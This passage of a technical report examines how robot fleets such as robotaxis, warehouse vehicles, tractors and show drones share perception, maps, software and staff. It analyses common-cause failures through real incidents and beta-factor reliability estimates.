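# Assuring the Safety of Robot Fleets That Share Sensors and Coordination

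## What robots in a fleet share

A robot fleet is a group of robots run by one operator or one control system, usually with common software. Robotaxis in a city, automated forklifts in a warehouse, delivery carts in a hospital and haul trucks in a mine work in fleets. Few of these robots rely only on their own sensors. A central computer sends them tasks, satellites or ceiling cameras give them their position, and in some systems other machines send them data about the people and vehicles those machines have detected. In what engineers call cooperative perception, a robot combines data from its own sensors with data from others to build a picture of its surroundings.

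Sharing sensor data helps because cameras cannot see through a rack or a lorry. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, simulated a four-lane highway and measured the percentage of surrounding vehicles that a car could locate to within five metres. When the car used only its own sensors, this percentage fell quickly with distance. When 30% of vehicles broadcast what they detected, it stayed above 88% out to 300 metres, and when 50% did, it exceeded 97%, provided that sensor and positioning errors were small.

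The same links also spread mistakes, so a wrong position, a faulty software update or an overloaded server can affect every robot that depends on it. When several units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Anyone who must show that a fleet is safe has to look for such causes in the links as well as in the robots.

### One detection, from camera to detour

Suppose a worker walks behind a storage rack towards a crossing of two aisles. A ceiling camera can see the worker clearly, but the nearby robots cannot. Software finds the worker in the image and computes their position using the camera's calibration, a stored mapping between pixels and points on the floor. It then sends a short message with the position, the time and usually a measure of uncertainty.

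A robot approaching the crossing receives the message and must combine it with its own detections. It converts the reported position into its own coordinates, allows for the delay since the measurement, and then decides whether the report and one of its detections concern the same person. Mohammadisarab and colleagues grouped the detections that lay closest together, but never put two detections from one sensor in the same group. They then merged each group into a single estimate by covariance intersection, which accounts for each report's stated uncertainty without assuming that the errors are independent. Avoiding that assumption is prudent if two senders may have relied on the same faulty reference.

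The camera and the robot also report to the fleet manager, the central software that assigns the robots' tasks and routes and controls their traffic. The fleet manager closes the crossing and sends a third robot down another aisle. The third robot has not detected anyone itself, so its detour depends on the camera's calibration, synchronized clocks, a wireless link, a matching rule and the fleet manager's map. An error in any of these could have sent it towards the worker instead.

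Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS simulated a corner of this kind with Hitachi. The institute's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes fixed sensors that act as a virtual traffic light, letting automated forklifts cross quickly when no person is near and slowing or stopping them otherwise. The forklifts that could benefit crossed in about 30% less time on average, without collisions. However, the simulated workers followed scripted paths. The institute also warns that relying on outside information brings new hazards.

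Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, describe a working system of six robots at a Volvo factory. The robots carry mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line, through an area they share with pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. They have no cameras and no lidar, the laser scanner that most such machines use to measure distances. A local group of computers uses fifteen ceiling cameras to mark each five-centimetre square of floor as free or occupied, and the robots receive motion plans by Wi-Fi. Each robot also carries its own short-range radar and a bumper that trigger emergency braking. These are the last means of stopping for a person, which is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury.

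### Positions, maps, software and staff

A shared detection is useful only if sender and receiver agree on where things are. Outdoors, they usually rely on satellite positioning. With real-time corrections from a fixed station, it is accurate to centimetres, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, but tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect the signals. Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection*, report positioning errors of up to several metres between tall buildings and message delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a position that was accurate when sent can be out of date when it arrives. The Volvo robots get their position reference from the ceiling cameras, which locate a printed marker on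 each robot once a second. Between these updates, each robot estimates its position from the rotation of its motors.

Robots in a fleet can share maps and hazard notices. When a Waymo robotaxi finds that a road has changed, it reroutes itself and automatically informs the operations centre and the rest of the fleet, according to Waymo (2020). Some of this information also goes outside the fleet. KTVU's *Waymo & Waze to collect pothole data in Bay Area* describes a plan to send pothole locations to local transport departments. In warehouses, fixed cameras can also supply hazard notices. Cutting Tool Engineering's *AI Camera* (2019) describes a product that steers robots made by MiR away from areas full of workers or fork trucks.

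Software is the least visible thing that robots share. Waymo (2023) presents it as an advantage that its driving system learns from road events across the whole fleet. But cars that run the same software can also share a fault, even if they never exchange messages. In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and the company recalled the fleet, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports.

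Robots in a fleet also share networks and computing services. At Volvo, all six robots use the factory's Wi-Fi, and a single database records their state. They also share one computer cluster, so none of them gets a new plan if it stops.

Finally, robots share human staff. In remote assistance, staff answer a robot's questions without driving it. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car's software evaluates the advice and stays in control of the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly 43 vehicles. That ratio works as long as cars need help at different times, but in a power cut or a flooded district, many could need it at once. The line between advice and control is also not always clear. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance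 workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) mentions a US-based response team that can move a stopped vehicle. After questioning seven operators, Senator Markey's office concluded that a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on the operators' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Robots can combine their views at different stages of processing. In early fusion, they exchange raw sensor data, such as lidar points or camera images. In intermediate fusion, each robot runs the first part of a neural network on its own data and sends the resulting feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode what the network has extracted from the scene. In late fusion, each robot detects objects itself and sends only a list of them.

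One formula covers all of them. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, write the receiver's perception, in slightly simplified form, as

y = g( f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ) )

where V is the receiver's own sensor data, A and the X's are the data of the other participants, f is the processing before sending and g the processing after receipt. In early fusion f does almost nothing and g contains the whole detector. In late fusion f contains the whole detector and g only matches and merges finished objects. Intermediate fusion cuts the network somewhere in the middle.

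The cut determines how much data must be sent. In *Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection via Feature Flow Prediction* (2023), a lidar point needs four numbers of four bytes each (three coordinates and a brightness), so a scan of 100,000 points takes 1.6 megabytes. A detected object needs eight such numbers, for its position, size, heading and confidence, so ten objects take 320 bytes. Recordings from real roads in *V2X-Seq* (2023), where a vehicle and roadside sensors worked together, show how much accuracy is lost by sending less data. The score below is a standard tracking measure that deducts missed objects, false objects and confused identities from 100%. The data rates are converted from bytes.

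| Fusion | What the sender transmits | Data rate | Tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw lidar points | About 104 Mbit/s | 56.03% |
| Intermediate | Feature maps | About 5 to 10 Mbit/s | 54.75% |
| Late | Finished objects | About 26 kbit/s | 53.18% |

Late fusion loses about three points here but sends roughly 4,000 times less data than early fusion. The loss was larger in *DAIR-V2X* (2022), also with real road data, where the same lidar detector scored 50.03 in average precision with early fusion and 41.90 with late fusion. Published data rates for late fusion range from several kilobits per second in *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) to a ceiling of 10 Mbit/s in *SGCP* (2026), because they depend on how many objects a robot reports and how often.

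Raw lidar points usually take up more space than feature maps, but the order can reverse. Open water returns very few lidar points, so in the simulated boats of *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) a frame of raw points took 0.101 megabytes, while the fixed-size feature maps took 93.441. Feature maps can also be too large for drones to share. *Fleets Need a Context Plane* (2026) measured 13.1 megabytes for each round of full feature sharing across a drone fleet, far more than a drone's radio can carry. An assessor needs the figure for the specific system being assessed.

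Intermediate fusion also requires sender and receiver to use the same network for the first stage. Otherwise the receiver cannot interpret the sender's feature map, and performance drops sharply. The known remedy is a separate translation model for every pair of networks, which *SimBEV2X* (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) describes as impractical at scale. A fleet that shares features therefore tends to share the first-stage network as well.

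The cut also determines what a sender can influence. In late fusion, a sender reports that an object exists at a certain place, but the receiver doesn't get the evidence behind the report. *VeriFuse* (2026) points out that when two senders disagree, the usual geometric rules for merging boxes cannot show why. In early fusion, a sender shares sensor data that the receiver's own detector still has to interpret, so a false object must at least resemble something a lidar could have measured. Feature maps fall between the two and are hard to check because people cannot interpret their numbers directly.

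### Central and peer coordination

Under central coordination, the robots report to a fleet manager and carry out its orders. Brorsson and colleagues divide the planning by timescale: schedules and routes cover hours, choices such as overtaking or waiting cover minutes, and the exact path covers seconds. Because the manager makes one consistent plan, it does not assign two robots the same stretch of aisle at the same moment. But the fleet depends on a single service, which is limited in what it can compute. Solving schedules and routes together is practical only for a few robots on a small road network, so larger systems split the problem and accept plans that may not be the best possible.

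Under peer coordination, each robot broadcasts to its neighbours and decides for itself. European road standards define two kinds of message for this, as Ostendorf and colleagues explain. A Cooperative Awareness Message gives the sender's own position and motion, and a Collective Perception Message adds the objects the sender has detected. No central computer can bring all the vehicles to a halt, but every receiver must align, match and judge the incoming data by itself, and two neighbours may have different pictures of the same junction.

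Most fleets mix the two. A robotaxi drives on its own software, gets its trips from a central service and requests advice from remote staff. In warehouses, the fleet management software and the robots may come from different companies and communicate through a common interface such as VDA 5050.

How much of this is in service differs between sectors.

| Setting | Typically shared | In service | Mainly research | Basis |
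|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Maps, hazard notices, software, remote staff; positions between connected cars | Robotaxi fleets; position broadcasts are spreading | Fusion of feature maps between vehicles | Waymo; Ostendorf and colleagues |
| Warehouses and factories | Orders, routes, site maps, views from fixed cameras | Fleet managers; Volvo's six camera-guided robots | Fixed sensors as traffic lights for forklifts | Brorsson and colleagues; Fraunhofer IKS |
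| Hospitals | Orders, building maps, control of lifts and doors | Delivery carts | Perception shared between carts | General industry practice |
| Mines | Corrected satellite positions, site maps, traffic orders | Driverless haul trucks | Fusion of feature maps between trucks | General industry practice |
| Farms | Satellite corrections, field boundaries, planned rows | Machines that steer themselves along set lines | Perception shared between machines | General industry practice |
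| Air | Positions and flight plans | Centrally planned flights | Fusion of feature maps between drones | General industry practice; *Fleets Need a Context Plane* |

Much of the academic literature is about fusing feature maps between vehicles, but this is rarely done on the road. The European and American message standards carry finished objects or tracks, which is late fusion, and Brorsson and colleagues describe shared perception between vehicles as still in early development, mostly in small set-ups. Results on feature sharing are therefore evidence about possible future systems. For most fleets now at work, shared orders, maps, software and staff matter more.

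### Accidents, attacks and those who judge

Sharing data can produce errors that nobody intended. In a highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, the fused picture contained ghost objects, vehicles that did not exist, although nobody falsified data. Ghost objects appeared even when the shared data were accurate. This can happen, for example, when two reports of the same car fail to merge and the receiver counts two cars.

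A participant can also fabricate data, deliberately sending false sensor data or detections to mislead the recipients. A digital signature offers limited protection because it only shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that a dishonest participant can change the data before signing it.

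Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause, and security is protection against deliberate interference. The two overlap in a fleet, since a fabricated message can cause a collision, but they require different evidence. Engineers can measure how often a radio link drops out and estimate the risk from that. An attacker chooses the moment and the target, so a long record without incidents is much less useful for predicting the next attempt.

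Several parties judge whether a fleet is safe enough, and each sees a different part of it. The manufacturer is responsible for the robot, including its brakes, sensors and onboard software. The integrator combines the robots, fleet manager, cameras, network and building into one installation. The operator runs it daily and decides on speeds, staffing and updates. In the Phoenix case, a safety committee inside Waymo reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving before the recall. Regulators, who grant and can withdraw permission, also divide the work among themselves. In a January 2026 letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo refers to a vehicle platform and an operating area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved, while the commission receives the company's passenger safety plan.

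The integrator's role is the easiest to leave unfilled. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the German institute that leads the protocol's technical development, notes that mobile robots and their fleet control are no longer inseparable, and that the robots must still meet local safety standards. A warehouse can therefore buy robots from two makers and a fleet manager from a third company. Each company may have sound evidence for its own product, but nobody may have checked what happens when all the robots lose their shared map.

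## Listing what the whole fleet depends on

To find such gaps, the integrator first lists everything that more than one robot relies on, such as a network, a map or a setting. For each item in this inventory of shared dependencies, the integrator records which robots use it, how its loss or an error in it would show, whether a robot can detect the error alone, and what the robot does next.

The simplest way to build the list is to work backwards from what a robot does. When a vehicle turns into an aisle, it acts on an order, a position and a map. The order came from the fleet manager over the wireless network, and the position came from a camera that relies on an earlier calibration. The search continues until it reaches things that nobody on site controls, such as satellites, the weather or city traffic lights, which went dark in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The list should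 include files, settings and staff as well as hardware, and it should give a version number for each file.

### A warehouse with 100 vehicles

A hypothetical warehouse has 100 driverless vehicles, 60 from one maker and 40 from another. Forty ceiling cameras locate the vehicles and the people, and one wireless network links everything to one fleet manager. Each vehicle also measures its wheel rotation and has a safety laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles without outside help.

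| Shared item | Vehicles that use it | If it fails | If it is wrong | Can a vehicle tell alone? | What the vehicle does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ceiling camera | Those in view, perhaps five | Positions stop in one zone | People and vehicles appear slightly out of place | Failure yes, small shift no | Drives a few metres on wheel measurements, then stops |
| Site map | 100 | No route after a restart | All routes shift by the same amount | Only if the scanner finds a rack where the map shows none | Follows the shifted route |
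| Time server | 100 | Clocks slowly drift apart | Old detections look new | No | Carries on |
| Wireless network | 100 | No orders or detections | Messages arrive late | Yes, if the clocks agree | Stops after a set delay |
| Fleet manager | 100 | No new orders | Two vehicles get the same aisle | Failure yes, wrong order only when the scanner detects the other vehicle | Waits, or obeys the wrong order |
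| Vehicle software | 60 or 40 | Vehicles do not start after an update | The same misjudgement in the same situation | No | Repeats the mistake |
| Scanner settings, copied from one file | 60 or 40 | Scanner signals a fault and the vehicle stops | Vehicles brake too late | No | Drives at full speed |
| Floor | All that cross a wet patch | Not applicable | Braking distances grow | Partly, from wheel slip | Brakes as on a dry floor |
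| Staff on shift | 100 | Stopped vehicles wait | Someone restarts a vehicle too early | No | Obeys |

The lines with a "no" in the fifth column need the most work, because small errors there can matter. If a forklift mast knocks a camera eight metres above the floor and tilts it by one degree, the reported position of a person directly below shifts by about 14 centimetres, and that of a person seen at 45 degrees by about 28. If a clock is half a second out, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second appears 75 centimetres from where they are. In each case, the message would look normal to the vehicle that receives it.

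Comparing the robots with each other can miss an error they all share. If a technician loads a map that is half a metre out, all 100 vehicles make the same error, so their positions are consistent and the fleet manager finds no conflict. Only a reference from outside the map, such as a rack that the scanner measures or a surveyed mark on the floor, can reveal the shift.

The table also makes some items look more independent than they are. The cameras, the network and the fleet manager each have their own line, but one electrical circuit may power all three. The integrator therefore has to check what each item depends on. A second server for the fleet manager protects against a broken disk, but if both servers load the same map file, an error in that file affects both.

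The reactions in the last column also need to be rechecked for the whole fleet, because a reaction that is harmless in one vehicle may not be harmless in 100. If 100 vehicles all stop wherever they are, they can block aisles and emergency exits.

### The same mistake in every car

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the federal road safety regulator the following February, the software could wrongly predict the path of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the truck. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's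 chief safety officer said in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* that neither car had riders in it.

Two cars hit the pickup, but the recall covered 444, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The error was in what the software predicted, so it could occur even when the sensors worked correctly. Without a separately designed check, a car has no independent way to test that prediction.

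Waymo knew that its cars ran the same software, but it had evidently not foreseen this way of towing a pickup. Although an inventory would not have predicted it either, the staff on duty would have known from one that after one car makes such a mistake, every car with that software version will probably repeat it in the same situation. That matters in the minutes after a first collision, when the operator can still keep other cars away. The recall report mentions no such measure between the two collisions.

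Sharing also made the repair easy. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024 without interrupting its ride service (Waymo, 2024). A faulty update could reach the whole fleet the same way, so the inventory should list the update system separately. It should list maps separately too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed in June 2024 for 672 vehicles, covered both the driving software and the map, each up to a stated release date.

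### Positions that vanish and positions that mislead

A shared input can be lost, or it can be wrong but plausible. When an input is lost, the data stop or arrive marked as invalid, and a robot can react after a set delay. A wrong but plausible input arrives on time, in the right format and within the expected range, so the robot has no obvious reason to reject it.

Farmers in the American Midwest experienced both during the Gannon solar storm of 10 to 12 May 2024. Many tractors there steer themselves by satellite positions, which they correct with data from fixed stations. In a solar storm, charged particles high in the atmosphere disturb or block the satellite signals. According to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*, the worst disruption lasted about six hours, but conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days, with position errors of up to ten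 metres.

Some machines lost their positions and stopped. In 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, a Nebraska farmer said the tractors were standing at the ends of the fields. Others kept driving on bad positions. In FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*, farmers in North Dakota reported tractors that were ten feet (three metres) off their line and going round in circles. A driver notices that at once, but smaller errors are harder to see. According to 404 Media, the dealership chain LandMark Implement warned that crops planted during the inaccurate periods would cause trouble at harvest, months later. Construction Equipment's *Solar Activity Knocks Out GPS* reports that the chain also advised customers to switch off the correction service, which is sensible when a bad correction can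 do more damage than none.

Farmers also struggled to tell that the cause was shared. Many suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). Unlike in the warehouse with the shifted map, where comparing vehicles revealed nothing, comparing tractors at least showed that the fault was not in just one of them, although it could not show where any of them really was.

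In John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*, the company's staff name two older receiver models as the most affected. The newer model tracks about 40 satellites at once and can discard the disturbed signals. John Deere has an interest in selling the newer receiver, but the explanation is plausible, so the inventory should list the receiver model and the source of the corrections rather than just "satellite positioning".

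The dependency could have been identified before the storm. Forecasters briefed airlines and electricity companies, MPR News reports, but did not know what the storm would do to farms, so they could not warn farmers. When the last major storm struck in 2003, less than 10% of industrial farm equipment relied on GPS. By 2024, about 70% of planted acres in the United States relied on automated guidance, according to Live Science. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her machine had no switch for planting manually.

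None of these sources counts the affected machines, and estimates of the damage differ widely. In *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn*, Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, traces the most common figure, $500 million in US losses, to initial assessments. *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025), from his university's news service, gives "an assumed $565 million". MPR News reports more than a billion dollars, and an average of $17,000 for each affected farm in the High Plains. These figures come from models. For one scenario, with four hours of downtime, corn at $4 a bushel and 75% of precision farms vulnerable, Griffin calculates losses from $282 million to $1,695 million. At the time, a farm lender quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* knew of scattered delays but no major disruption.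 The storm is good evidence that one cause can stop or misdirect machines across several states at once, but it gives little indication of the cost.

### Wind, settings and 500 drones

Drone shows depend unusually heavily on shared inputs. Each drone flies through its own series of timed points, and the type that flew at Docklands in Melbourne has no onboard system for detecting its neighbours. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), these drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and relied on accurate positions and timing to avoid collisions. All 500 used one Wi-Fi network, one station for satellite corrections and one laptop.

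On 14 July 2023 all of that equipment was working at launch, and every drone had an accurate position eight minutes before. The investigators ruled out false satellite signals because the positions on the laptop matched security camera footage. The common cause was the wind, which over the harbour was more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots. The crew had measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level. The pilot remarked before the launch that nobody had tested for gusts at show height, but the crew took no further readings.

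Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the laptop listed 45 drones with errors, most of them for being out of position. Another 78 followed in the next half minute. The swarm then moved towards the show area as programmed. Drones collided and crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary beyond which they turn back or, if that fails, cut their motors. Of the 500 drones, 427 fell into the water. As many as ten signalled an autopilot failure at the same time, although the pilot had never seen more than one do so.

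A software version that the operator received in April 2023 displayed the strongest wind that any drone was meeting, calculated from the drones' tilt and motor speed. This information could have led the pilot to stop the show, but the pilot did not know about the display, and it gave no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit. The dependency on wind was therefore well known and even measured, but the person who had to act on the measurement did not receive it. An inventory that records how an error shows should also record who will see it.

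The fallback was also unsuitable for the whole fleet. Each drone could return to its launch point by itself, but the ATSB notes that ordering the entire swarm to do so would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot instead tried to make the drones hold their positions. The first command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. The second reached every drone still connected, but within about a minute the laptop lost contact with almost 400.

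At the drone show in Orlando on 21 December 2024, the wind was light but the settings were wrong. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports the final findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The pilot had entered the centre of the show about five metres from its correct position and the heading about seven degrees off. Together these errors moved the flight area about 18 metres towards the spectators. The software also assigned drones to the wrong paths, some of which crossed at take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

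The pilot lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35 News' *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). One drone weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy at roughly 70 km/h, and he needed open-heart surgery.

The wrong values were all valid numbers. Before take-off, the system showed green for every drone except two, which the crew removed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Green evidently meant that the drones were ready to fly, but it did not confirm that the plan was in the right place.

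The geofence should have limited the damage, but the seven-degree rotation had also brought it too close to the audience, according to the preliminary report. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the fence's buffer from five metres to one, and the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The flight paths and the geofence both took their orientation from the same typed number, so one error made both wrong. This shared dependence is easy to miss in an inventory that lists them as separate items.

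The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. That is accurate but doesn't explain why one person's typing error could misplace 500 drones without anyone noticing. The company already knew these settings mattered, and conceded that its procedures "were not followed that night". According to FOX 35 News, the company now requires two certified pilots, independent verification of the show's parameters and locked flight settings.

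In a British incident with the same type of drone, a false altitude estimate was as plausible as the false heading in Orlando, but it affected only one drone. Britain's air accident investigator found that vibration in that drone, possibly from a worn motor, led to the false estimate (AAIB, 2025). The software calculated that the drone was descending and made it climb out of the formation to 196 metres, where its motors cut out. It fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the closed-off area.

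### Why incidents do not give a rate

Robotaxis and drone shows are prominent in the public record partly because of reporting rules. American vehicle manufacturers file their recalls with a regulator, and air accident investigators publish their findings. But if two haul trucks nearly collide in a mine, or a fleet manager sends forty warehouse carts into the same aisle, the only record may be in the company's own files. An assessor of such a fleet should ask the operator for its stoppage and near-miss logs rather than rely on published accidents.

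Whether an incident is published also depends on its outcome. A wrong map that never brought a vehicle near a person leaves no report, although a vehicle using the same map could injure someone the following week. Early accounts change, too. The NTSB's preliminary report on Orlando emphasized that the crew had not sent the drones a file of final flight paths, while its final report put the misplaced centre first.

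A list of incidents gives no failure rate unless someone also records the exposure, meaning how often the same failure could have happened. Waymo's recall report describes the towing arrangement in Phoenix as "exceptionally rare" but doesn't give the number of encounters. Two Waymo cars collided with the pickup. If no others encountered it, the software failed every time, but if 50 more passed it safely, the software failed in 2 of 52 encounters, or about 4%.

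The right unit of exposure depends on the dependency. For Docklands it is the show, because one gust affected all 500 drones, and counting 500 separate flights would greatly overstate the evidence. The Orlando pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years, which is some evidence of that pilot's record but little evidence of how often shows fail across the industry. For a warehouse map, an operator can count the times staff have loaded a new version, and for a time server, the hours it has run. The operator can start recording these numbers on the day it writes the inventory, with one counter for each line.

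## Estimating how many robots can fail at once

With such counters running, an operator can divide a robot's failures by its working hours to get a failure rate. The rate helps with ordering spare parts, but an operator can learn little from it about how many robots will fail together. Suppose that each of 100 robots fails once in 10,000 hours on average. In 200,000 hours, or 23 years of round-the-clock work, the fleet will have about 2,000 failures. If they all happen separately, a technician deals with one roughly every four days. If 1,900 happen separately and the other 100, one from each robot, happen in the same minute, the whole fleet stops once in those 23 years, but the failure rate per robot is the same.

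### Separate and shared failures

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people rely on for protection, has a simple way of calculating this. The beta-factor model splits the failure rate of a unit, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one unit alone. The second covers failures whose cause affects every unit at once, so β is the fraction of a unit's failures with such a cause.

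In the fleet above, λ is 0.0001 per hour. If β is 0.05, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 per hour, or one fleet-wide stop every 200,000 hours. Each robot also fails on its own at a rate of 0.000095 per hour. The probability that ten particular robots all do so in the same hour is 0.000095¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴¹. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten robots out of 100, so the probability that ten or more fail in the same hour is about 10⁻²⁷.

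An event with that probability would happen once in several trillion times the age of the universe. If ten robots stop within an hour, they therefore almost certainly share a cause, and the operator should look for it before restarting any of them. The probability applies only to independent failures, so it doesn't show that the fleet is safe.

### Where β comes from

Engineers devised β for small redundant systems, such as two valves on one pipe, either of which can stop the flow. They need to know how often both valves fail together. A fleet may have hundreds of robots, and they mostly do not back each other up, so applying β to a fleet is only an analogy.

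The least reliable step is choosing a value for the beta factor, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, provides a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as the separation of the units, but the points for each answer come from engineering judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) checked such judgements against operating records from six oil and gas installations, using about 12,000 maintenance reports to separate independent failures from those with a shared cause.

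The shared fraction, β, was higher than engineers had assumed. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues suggest 12% instead of the usual handbook's 5%. For fire dampers, the flaps that close ventilation ducts in a fire, they suggest 20% instead of 5%. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures at all in certain types of equipment. Even after the failures are counted, β depends on the method of estimation. For example, of 44 dangerous damper failures that had gone undetected until a test or an emergency, 23 belonged to a common-cause event. That is about half, well above the suggested 20%.

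Data on offshore valves are poor evidence about forklifts, but they show how far off a plausible guess can be. With a β of 0.20, all 100 robots would stop at once every 5.7 years on average, instead of every 23. A short trial cannot settle which value is right, because the chance of a year without a fleet-wide stop is about 84% with the higher β and 96% with the lower one. A year of operation provides only 8,760 hours of exposure to a shared cause, even though the 100 robots together accumulate 876,000 hours.

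### Causes that stop part of the fleet

The model also assumes that a shared cause stops every robot, but several causes in the warehouse inventory would stop only some of them, such as the five vehicles in view of one camera or the 60 from one maker. Suppose each shared event stops a random fifth of the 100 robots. To give each robot the same failure rate as before, these events must happen five times as often, so about 20 robots stop together every 4.6 years. A single robot's maintenance record would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a log of which robots stopped at the same time.

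Another assumption is that λ already includes the shared causes. If a manufacturer measured λ by running single robots on a test track, the figure includes worn motors and software crashes, but not failures of the customer's wireless network. The integrator should estimate the rate for each known shared item separately and add up the rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet manager fails twice a year, the network fails once a year, and a bad map or update stops every robot once in five years. That makes 3.2 fleet-wide stops a year, or about one every four months. The beta-factor model's estimate of one in 23 years adds little to this total. β is better kept for shared causes that nobody has thought of.

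Adding up failure rates still misses joint failures in which nothing breaks. A shared service can work exactly as designed but have too little capacity when many robots need it at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

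The main account of what followed is Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call cars back, only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers began to take longer. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and tried to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.

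The cars made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in the affected area. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed it to the commission three weeks later.

The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* both report it as a number of robotaxis. The 829 cars made about two such stops each on average. Waymo also points out that some cars stopped because of congestion or another stationary vehicle rather than a dark signal, so the total is an upper limit on the long waits for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports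 that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings cannot have involved a long stop.

The best source on the harm is the city's own account, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA)* (2026). Between 2 pm and midnight the city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the Saturday before. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 pm. Ambulance staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car held up a fire crew on its way to an active fire. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Immobilized cars also blocked public transport in seven incidents, once for 41 minutes.

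Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline was thus a second shared service that ran out of capacity that evening. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to it during another emergency, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. KQED reports that, from July 2026, a California law required such lines to connect emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds.

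These records were not designed to measure what the cars did, and SFMTA acknowledges that it often cannot separate the cars' effect from that of the blackout. It also believes that its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that emergency crews had moved two cars by hand, but the city documented at least four incidents in which they did. The individual delays, with times from the dispatch records, are stronger evidence than the totals.

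Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the street still have to get through the dark junctions.

### How a queue of cars builds up

The requests that overloaded Waymo's staff are not public. All seven operators that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their cars need help. The following example therefore uses invented numbers, which are not an estimate for Waymo.

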